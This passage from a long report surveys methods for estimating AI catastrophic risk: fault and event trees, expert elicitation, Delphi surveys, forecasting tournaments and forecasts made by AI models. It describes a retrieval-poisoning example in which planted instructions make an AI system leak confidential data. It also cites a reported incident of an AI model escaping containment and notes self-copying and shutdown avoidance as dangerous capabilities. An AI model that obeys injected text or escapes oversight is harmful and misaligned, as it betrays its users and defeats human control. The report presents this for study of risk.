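A shutdown therefore kills an average of 6.32 people through longer ambulance journeys, and the expected harm is 0.112 × 6.32, or about 0.7 deaths per year. The 30-day shutdown would happen about once in 90 years, but it accounts for almost a third of the expected deaths.

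The event tree alone is still a conditional analysis, because it assumes the shutdown has happened. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, a guide from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, notes that traditional PRA often starts by assuming an initiating event. For AI, it suggests events such as a hostile user getting past a model's refusals, further training that changes a model's behaviour, or a sudden jump in capabilities. The fault tree adds an estimate of how often the initiating event is expected to happen, which conditional severity analysis leaves out.

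### The Reactor Safety Study and its review

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was the first large-scale use of both event trees and fault trees, according to Jackson and colleagues. A team under the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen modelled two existing plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Each event tree started with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. Fault trees supplied the probability that each system would fail when needed.

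The team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and concluded that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. They also found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been regulators' main concern. They could not have discovered this by assuming the worst pipe break from the start.

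In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation from the AEC. The group endorsed the trees and wanted regulators to use them more widely. But it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in their figures, and it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It criticised some of the statistics, the thin data behind many estimates and the handling of failures with a common cause. It also called the executive summary a poor description of the report. Many people had read only that summary, which compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites.

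The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The study had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as important. It was therefore more useful for identifying what deserved attention than for estimating the exact size of the risk.

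### Searching for hazards and estimating in bands

Reactor engineers could look up how often pumps and valves fail, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They keep the basic structure of PRA but change how the analyst finds hazards and how precisely she estimates them.

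Assessors look for hazards in four kinds of "aspect". Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is the information it has about fields such as virology. Affordances are the access and tools that let it act, such as an internet connection. Impact domains are the parts of society or nature that the system could harm. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for that system while holding the others fixed, and looks for harms that this would make possible.

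She considers both competence and incompetence. A system that plans well could help someone carry out an attack, while a system that misunderstands a power grid could cause a blackout by accident. A deeper assessment also covers combinations. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a system with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network, which could plan attacks that would be impossible without all three.

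This procedure is meant to shrink Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for everything the analyst has not thought of, but an assessor who covers dozens of aspects cannot study each one closely. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this loss of depth and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

The assessor then traces the route from each hazard to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. In one of their examples, an AI system consults a store of documents before it answers questions. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system adds it to the store. Later, while handling a routine question, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. The assessor estimates the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.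 In its simplest form, the calculation is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

She can choose bands instead of giving exact values. The framework has nine likelihood bands, most covering a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Its six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for financial and other damage. A table converts each pairing of a likelihood band and a severity band into a risk level from 0 to 9.

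The attack from the health ministry's list, which kills 400 people and has a 1 in 2 chance of happening each year, gets level 5. The pathogen, which kills a million people, gets either level 4 or level 5, because its annual probability of 1 in 10,000 lies on the border between two likelihood bands. A near-tie arguably reflects the uncertainty in that probability better than a firm ranking would. But the bands are very wide. Multiplying the ends of the pathogen's severity band by those of the higher likelihood band gives a range of 4 to 3,500 expected deaths per year, all at level 5.

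The final report card shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects, so that averaging does not hide a serious scenario. If assessors on a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, the highest well-justified estimate stands. Taking the highest value is cautious, but it gives a system with 40 scenarios at level 5 the same top score as a system with one. A separate table counts the scenarios in each pair of bands, and a regulator would need to read it alongside the report card.

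Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to distinguish between very low probabilities and that a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise. They released the accompanying workbook in November 2024 as an early test version.

### Six steps to a distribution of losses

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, choose depth over breadth. Their method, which the research organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, aims to produce an actual figure for a small number of scenarios. It rests on one formula:

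Expected harm per year = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They first choose the scenarios. For cyber attacks, they combine types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 possibilities. They discard the unrealistic ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded military systems, and keep a few that represent common or especially important attacks.

In the second step, they break each scenario into parameters. For misuse, they split the frequency of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could affect these differently, by bringing in new attackers or by letting existing ones work faster. They divide the probability of success into the stages of the attack, using AND and OR gates as in a fault tree.

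In the third step, the team set a baseline by estimating every parameter for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They draw the estimates from historical rates and case studies where these exist, and ask specialists to check them. Loss of control has no such baseline, because it cannot happen without AI systems.

The fourth step is to choose risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI model that could help estimate the parameters. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because they are cheap and work for any model. Trials that measure how much AI helps real people would be better evidence, but they are expensive and soon go out of date. A benchmark also stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it.

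In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift, which is the change due to AI. They judge how likely an attacker would be to complete a given stage with access to a hypothetical model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Their answers for about five levels of difficulty give a curve that maps benchmark score to probability. The team can then estimate the probability for a new model from the curve without consulting the experts again, though the estimate depends on the quality of the experts' judgement.

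An invented example shows how the uplift builds up:

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Probability of success | 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 2 times |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 times |
| Expected loss per year | $4 million | $22.5 million | 5.6 times |

No single parameter more than doubles, but the expected loss rises more than fivefold because the increases multiply. Someone who looked only at whether AI made each attack more likely to succeed would miss most of the change.

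The last step accounts for uncertainty. For each parameter, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The team fits a probability distribution to each set of answers. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws one value for every parameter, calculates the annual loss, and repeats this many times. Each run takes all its values from the same expert, so that if an expert is pessimistic about every parameter, the calculated loss reflects that.

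Suppose that the loss exceeds a billion dollars in 900 of 10,000 runs. This means there is a 9 per cent chance that the *average* annual loss is above a billion dollars, not a 9 per cent chance of losing more than that next year. The simulation varies only what the experts are unsure of, and leaves out random variation from year to year. Actual losses in a bad year could be far higher than the average, especially if they have the kind of long tail described in the previous section. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates the total risk in such cases, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

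### What the total leaves out

A PRA total covers only the scenarios in the model. To account for others, engineers can add a "leak" term to a gate, a small probability that the outcome happens by a route the model doesn't include. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. They admit that their selection favours attacks that have been common in the past, but think this is reasonable for a 12-month forecast because entirely new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total. The same selection would be much less reasonable for a five-year forecast.

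For this reason, the 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds. If the scenarios behind the $22.5 million in the example accounted for 40 per cent of all losses, the true figure would be about $56 million. Nobody knows the actual percentage, and there is no agreed test of when a set of scenarios is large enough. An estimate is also only a lower bound if the analyst has not overestimated the risk from the scenarios she included.

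Dividing an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate and shows more clearly where a safeguard would help, but it can also make the overall estimate too low. Every step under an AND gate multiplies the result by a number below 1. If an analyst adds two steps that attackers could skip, and gives each an 80 per cent chance of success, she wrongly lowers her estimate by 36 per cent. Murray and colleagues therefore leave out steps that would help an attacker but are not essential. They also warn that experts who estimate narrow steps separately may each have a different attack in mind, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that someone could carry out.

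### When one cause defeats several defences

In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The cables served several safety systems, and the fire disabled many of them at once. An analyst who had put those systems under an AND gate and multiplied their separate failure rates would have considered such a loss almost impossible.

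The hospital example has the same weakness. It treats getting in, escaping the software and wiping the backups as independent, although a skilled attacker is better at all three. Suppose that a skilled gang makes one attempt in five and beginners make the rest:

| Step | Skilled gang | Beginners | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Escaping the software | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
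| Wiping the backups | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.576 | 0.003 | 0.118 |

The average for each step is the same as in the fault tree, but the probability that an attempt succeeds roughly quadruples, from 0.028 to 0.118, because the same attackers tend to succeed at every step. With four attempts a year, the chance of at least one shutdown rises from 11 to 39 per cent.

Under an OR gate, ignoring correlation makes a risk look too large. If the outdated server let in only attackers who would have succeeded with a phishing email anyway, the chance of getting in would be 0.20, not 0.28. But long attack routes consist mainly of steps that must all succeed, so underestimating the risk is the greater worry.

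AI is likely to strengthen these correlations. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection, yet most current risk models treat such steps as independent. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their own method does not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although more people would presumably try an attack that had become easier.

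An analyst can model the common cause directly, as the split between the gang and the beginners does. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it, does this for many causes at once. But modelling dependence can require many estimates. Among n parameters, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could be correlated, which is 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. In a Bayesian network, an event with five yes-or-no causes needs a separate probability for each of the 32 combinations of causes. Jackson and colleagues consider this a strong argument for small models, since the extra estimates can add more uncertainty than they remove.

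### Fixed models and events that have not happened

Most risk models describe a typical attack against a typical defence at a single moment, but real attackers and defenders respond to each other. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing attacks on a detection system. An analyst who treats every attempt as a fresh trial with the same odds will underestimate the chance that one eventually gets through, because attackers learn from their first 100 failures and design the next attempt accordingly.

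Analysts could build such reactions into the model, but each one needs more parameters, and a standard Bayesian network cannot represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. They could instead keep the model simple and revise it often. The workshop participants generally preferred to revise it when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. They doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep models up to date.

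The hardest problem is checking whether the estimates are right. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened. When an event is rare, several years without it provide little evidence of its probability. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 per year, the probability of ten years without one is about 90 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, that probability is about 99 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give an analyst who was undecided between the two figures little reason to prefer the lower one.

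She can still test parts of the risk model. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices access to an AI model and compare their performance on a task with that of novices without it. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such studies so that others can compare them with the results. They also identify a prediction that security firms could check against real attacks. One of their risk models implies a large rise in "double extortion", in which criminals both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them, once AI models can solve nearly all of a benchmark called BountyBench. If AI models reach that level and these attacks do not rise, some part of the risk model is wrong.

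A successful test of one step would not validate the whole chain. A sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies each input to see how much the result changes, would not validate it either. It can show how much the conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate, but the result can be stable even when the model omits the sequence of events that eventually causes the disaster.

### Several models, and what each is good enough for

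Jackson and colleagues propose addressing these weaknesses by using several models instead of searching for the best one. First, different decisions need different models. A regulator deciding whether a system is too dangerous to release needs a model that is accurate near the limit of acceptable risk, while someone choosing safeguards needs one that accurately describes how the harm comes about. Second, analysts can compare models built on different assumptions. If the results agree, analysts can be more confident in them, and if the results differ, they can find out which assumption is responsible. Weather forecasters and epidemiologists already combine models this way, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI analysts have no such record for setting the weights, and models that draw on the same few experts may produce similar results because they share the same mistakes.

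The workshop paper also concludes that a model can be good enough for ranking safeguards but not for setting a risk threshold, a level of probability and harm above which a risk is unacceptable. Two models may give very different totals and still rank the same safeguard first. A lower bound may be enough for ranking, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, because the omitted scenarios could put the true risk above the threshold. Jackson and colleagues suggest using conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates for thresholds.

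The hospital example supports this, with one reservation. Suppose that the ministry will tolerate a 20 per cent annual chance of a shutdown. The model with independent steps puts the hospitals safely below the limit at 11 per cent, and the model with two kinds of attacker puts them well above it at 39 per cent. The ministry cannot use the threshold until it knows which model is closer to the truth. Now suppose that it can afford one of three safeguards:

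| Safeguard | Fall in shutdowns, independent steps | Fall in shutdowns, two kinds of attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Offline copies, which cut every attacker's chance of wiping the backups to 0.10 | 80 per cent | 89 per cent |
| An email and network filter that keeps out all beginners but no skilled gangs | 43 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Training that cuts every attacker's chance of getting in by a third | 33 per cent | 33 per cent |

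Both models rank the offline copies first, so the ministry can choose them without settling the argument about the total. The models disagree about second place. The filter looks better than the training if the steps are independent, but it is nearly useless if skilled gangs cause almost all the shutdowns. A ranking is more reliable than a total when models differ only in their estimates of how large the danger is, but the ranking can change too when they differ about who causes it.

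## Where the probabilities come from and how far they can be trusted

The hospital example used invented probabilities. An analyst studying a real AI catastrophe has few records from which to estimate them, so she usually has to ask people what they think. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources that estimate the chance of disasters such as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Of these, 45 per cent relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on AI.

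### How opinions become a number

In expert elicitation, researchers define an event and a period, choose experts, ask each for a probability, and combine the answers. Combining them helps when the experts make independent errors, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. It helps much less when the experts share a bias, and Beard and colleagues note that many of the fields these experts come from are close-knit.

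The wording of a question can affect the estimate as much as the choice of experts. When researchers surveying the general public rephrased a question about existential risk, the median answer fell from 5 per cent to about 1 in 15 million.

The method of pooling experts' estimates can also change the result. If eight experts out of ten answer 1 per cent and the other two answer 60 per cent, the median is 1 per cent but the mean is 12.8 per cent. Multiplying medians along a chain of steps can also mislead. Suppose that three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 10, 50 and 90 per cent respectively, and the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe at 90, 50 and 10 per cent. The product of the two medians is 25 per cent. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 9, 25 and 9 per cent, with a median of 9 per cent. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by taking all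 the values in each simulation run from the same expert.

Roger Cooke's "classical" method for combining experts' estimates gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. According to Beard and colleagues, it has outperformed simple averaging in multiple studies. The test questions must resemble the real one, though, and such questions are hard to write for an event without precedent.

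In the Delphi method, which RAND developed, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own over several rounds. Sharing reasons clears up misunderstandings, and anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group. After the first round, however, the answers are no longer independent.

Formal models do not remove the need for judgement either. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic, which differed by a factor of more than ten million although both came from the same simple model.

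### A one-in-five chance of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. It divided AI risk into 24 types, ranging from unfair discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated the severity of only the types they said they knew about, so each type had between 34 and 163 raters.

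Each expert distributed 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, the question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over the next five years. They answered once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards.

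Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figures were 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12 per cent when the experts assumed pragmatic safeguards, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different safeguards.

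These numbers depend heavily on the meaning of "catastrophic". A risk reached that level if it caused more than a million deaths, at least 100 billion dollars in losses, or harm such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state, so a catastrophe need not kill anyone. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and the researchers told experts to use the highest level that any kind reached. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) left out this distinction in its opening sentence, which described a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions".

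The financial threshold for "catastrophic" may be quite easy to reach. The question did not require the harm to come from a single event, so an expert could reasonably have added up five years of losses. The FBI reported nearly 21 billion dollars in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. At that rate, reported American losses alone would exceed 100 billion dollars in five years. AI accounts for only part of that crime, but an expert who expected it to drive much more fraud could have chosen "catastrophic" without imagining any disaster.

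Asking the experts to divide probability among five severity levels may also have raised the estimates. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among listed options tend towards an even split, which here would put 20 per cent on catastrophe. The experts' average severity for the top risks was about 3.5 on the five-point scale, whereas an even split gives 3, so they were not simply splitting evenly. But an expert who considered a catastrophe very unlikely would still have had to move far from an even split to give it 1 point, and could not easily have expressed one chance in 10,000.

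Adding the 24 figures together would also not give the overall chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how the risks are related. With 18 risks at 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent and 10 per cent if they were all aspects of the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

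A reader of *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the team's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered whether the experts were estimating the risk that AI adds or any risk that involves AI, as it becomes part of almost everything. The question about harm "from" a risk can be read either way.

### From one in five to one in 300

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, used a much higher threshold for a catastrophe when it surveyed its own panel in May and June 2026. More than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or over 800 million people, had to die by the end of it. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability of AI causing such a catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050.

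The Institute has asked about similar outcomes in other ways. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*), in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. In 2023 the Institute ran a smaller study with one group "concerned" about AI and another "sceptical". Since September 2026 it has also published forecasts by AI models on a website called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO).

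| | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 2025 | AI risk specialists | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 21.5 per cent by 2030, for the highest of 24 risks |
| Institute's panel, 2026 | AI experts | Over 10 per cent of people die within five years | 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 |
| Institute's panel, 2026 | AI experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62 per cent by 2050 |
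| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | Human extinction | 3 per cent; 0.38 per cent by 2100 |
| Two-group study, 2023 | Concerned; sceptical | Existential catastrophe | 25 per cent; 0.1 per cent by 2100, at the start |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Four AI models | At least 10 per cent of people die | 0.47 per cent by 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 |

The highest Delphi estimate is about 72 times the Institute's figure for 2030. Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of the event, and the Institute's survey provides a rough check. Its panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert put it at 62 per cent by 2050, which is 31 times the same panel's figure for a catastrophe by the same year.

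The estimates can also be compared for a date closer to 2030. The experts gave one-in-four odds that the smaller event would happen by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens at all. A quarter of 62 per cent is about 16 per cent, roughly 50 times the panel's 0.3 per cent for a catastrophe. Multiplying medians is unreliable, as shown above, and 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. However, the Delphi experts could also count harm to privacy or democracy. The two panels may therefore disagree much less than their estimates of 21.5 and 0.3 per cent suggest.

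The remaining gap has several possible causes. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the Institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues also recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and had them rate the dangers they work on. They accept that these specialists may be more worried than other experts and less well calibrated than practised forecasters. Nobody has asked both panels both questions, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributes.

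The estimates also depend on how capable AI becomes. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the Institute's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.08 per cent. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figure is 1 per cent, about 12 times as high.

### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

Definitions cannot explain the largest gap in the table, because both groups in the 2023 study answered the same question. The concerned group began with a median of 25 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics with 0.1 per cent, a 250-fold difference. According to the Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the organisers recruited 11 people for each group because they disagreed strongly. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how much experts disagree in general, though people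 often quote it as one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all subject experts, whom the organisers found through the study's funder and the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common.

In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters gave probabilities that differed about eightfold. The outcomes being estimated were not identical, since an existential catastrophe can fall short of extinction, but most of the 250-fold difference seems to come from how the organisers chose the groups.

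The study still helped to show why people disagree. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, with a median of 80 hours' work among the sceptics and 31 among the concerned. By the end, the median forecast was 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and 20 per cent among the concerned, still a 167-fold difference. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement. The groups also gave similar probabilities that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, at 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned.

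Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimate was 40 per cent in the concerned group and 30 per cent among the sceptics. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

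The participants then looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two sides closer together. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Most of the disagreement may therefore remain even with more evidence over the next few years.

### Forecasts by AI models

AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading AI models, which at its launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. On 10 September 2026, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.01 per cent within 12 months, 0.47 per cent by 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100. The estimate for 2030 is close to that of the Institute's human experts, but the estimate for 2050 is three times theirs. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 per cent (Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra).

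Because models don't tire, the Institute can ask them hundreds of related questions and repeat the questions whenever something changes. It also asks how the forecasts would change if AI advanced faster. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

The main argument for trusting these forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. The benchmark scores questions once their answers are known, so the result is good evidence of skill at questions of that kind, but weaker evidence of skill at estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. The four models are also a poor substitute for four independent experts. Two companies made all four, and the models learned from text that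 includes many people's published estimates of AI risk, which may partly explain why they agree with the experts.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to justify government policy, particularly policies that restrict people's freedom, though they do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. A government that bans the release of open-weight models owes an explanation to those who lose by it, and citing a forecast of 3 per cent is not an explanation unless the forecasters can explain how they reached that figure.

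A forecaster can try to estimate the probability of human extinction by AI from past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Car insurers rely on past cases, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The industrial revolution and the extinction of other animals are weak evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A theory works for asteroids, because physicists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ by orders of magnitude.

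Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained probabilities for rare events. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1 per cent, so reports 1 per cent for a one-in-a-million event. The two differ on only about one event in 100, and then by less than a percentage point, so the difference in their average scores is easily lost in random variation. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalises forecasters when something they called nearly impossible happens, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that F scored better. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

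They also give reasons why estimates may be too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and concern about existential risk draws people to forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that occurs, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the upper end of her range. A small overestimate can have drastic effects, because if the harm is billions of deaths, even a 1 per cent chance makes almost any precaution look worthwhile, including a halt to AI development.

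Part of the argument about track records is weaker than it looks, because the enormous numbers arise from having F and G answer different questions, most of them about ordinary events. If F and G answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1 per cent chance, the logarithmic score would distinguish between them after roughly a thousand questions. Researchers could collect that many about events such as dam failures and shipwrecks. It would be harder to establish whether skill at predicting dam failures carries over to AI.

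By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so these results are not yet a basis for deciding whose long-term estimates to trust.

However, the results count against another of Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements, that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts if anyone does. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and the subject experts had given 8.6 per cent. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated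 the risk from it.

### What defenders of forecasting reply

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty also weakens their own argument. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested adding that policies should also help if the risk is high. This is a fair objection to their conclusion, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, which is a view about politics more than about forecasting.

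In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a more modest case for forecasts. He argues that people will go on discussing existential risk anyway, so it is useful to record how their beliefs about the risks and the policies change. A series of estimates from the same panel can show that opinion has moved even if every estimate is wrong by the same factor. Beard and colleagues make the stronger claim that choosing between risks requires some quantification. They want researchers to use better methods, especially structured ones such as Delphi, and to stop repeating poor estimates when more careful ones exist.

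Evidence has also accumulated since July 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that little could change anyone's mind about extinction from AI. The sceptics in the 2023 study said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, such as AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, would raise their estimates. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. This is the kind of evidence the sceptics were asking for, though not exactly the demonstration they described, and it means forecasters no longer have to reason from theory alone.

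### A tiny estimate and the argument behind it

Very low estimates face a problem of their own. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set it out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. Any estimate depends on an argument, which may contain a false assumption, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic. If A means that the argument is sound, the probability of a disaster is:

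P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A)

The argument supplies only the first of these terms, P(disaster | A). Suppose it puts that probability at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the probability of disaster is one in 10,000. The second half of the formula then contributes one in 10 million, about 100 times as much as the first, so the overall estimate is also about one in 10 million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw, so checking the argument again would be more useful than calculating its result more precisely.

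One such mistake occurred in the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons because they had assumed that one form of lithium in it would be inert. The lithium reacted, and the explosion reached 15 megatons.

The same reasoning changes high estimates much less. If a forecaster's argument puts the risk at 0.01 per cent, there may still be a one-in-ten chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is 1 per cent. Her overall estimate should then be about 0.11 per cent, 11 times as high. If her argument puts the risk at 25 per cent and she makes the same allowance for error, her estimate falls only to 22.6 per cent. AIRO's 0.01 per cent for the next 12 months is therefore harder to defend as accurate to within a factor of ten than the concerned group's 25 per cent. A fault tree can produce an even smaller figure by multiplying the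 probabilities of many steps, but an analyst should not believe that figure unless she thinks the tree is at least as unlikely to be wrong as the catastrophe is to happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the principle but draw a different conclusion from it. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who makes a similar point about errors in risk assessment, and observe that no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so the correction has to be a guess. But omitting the correction is also a guess, because it treats the argument as certainly sound.

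### Reporting what nobody knows

All these methods reduce an expert's opinion to a single probability or a probability distribution over several outcomes. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that this hides the most important information, which is how much the expert does not know. He proposes also reporting two numbers called belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not.

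In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. One of the three sides seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

For an AI catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Then:

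Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

Very different opinions can produce the same probability:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the half-known die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
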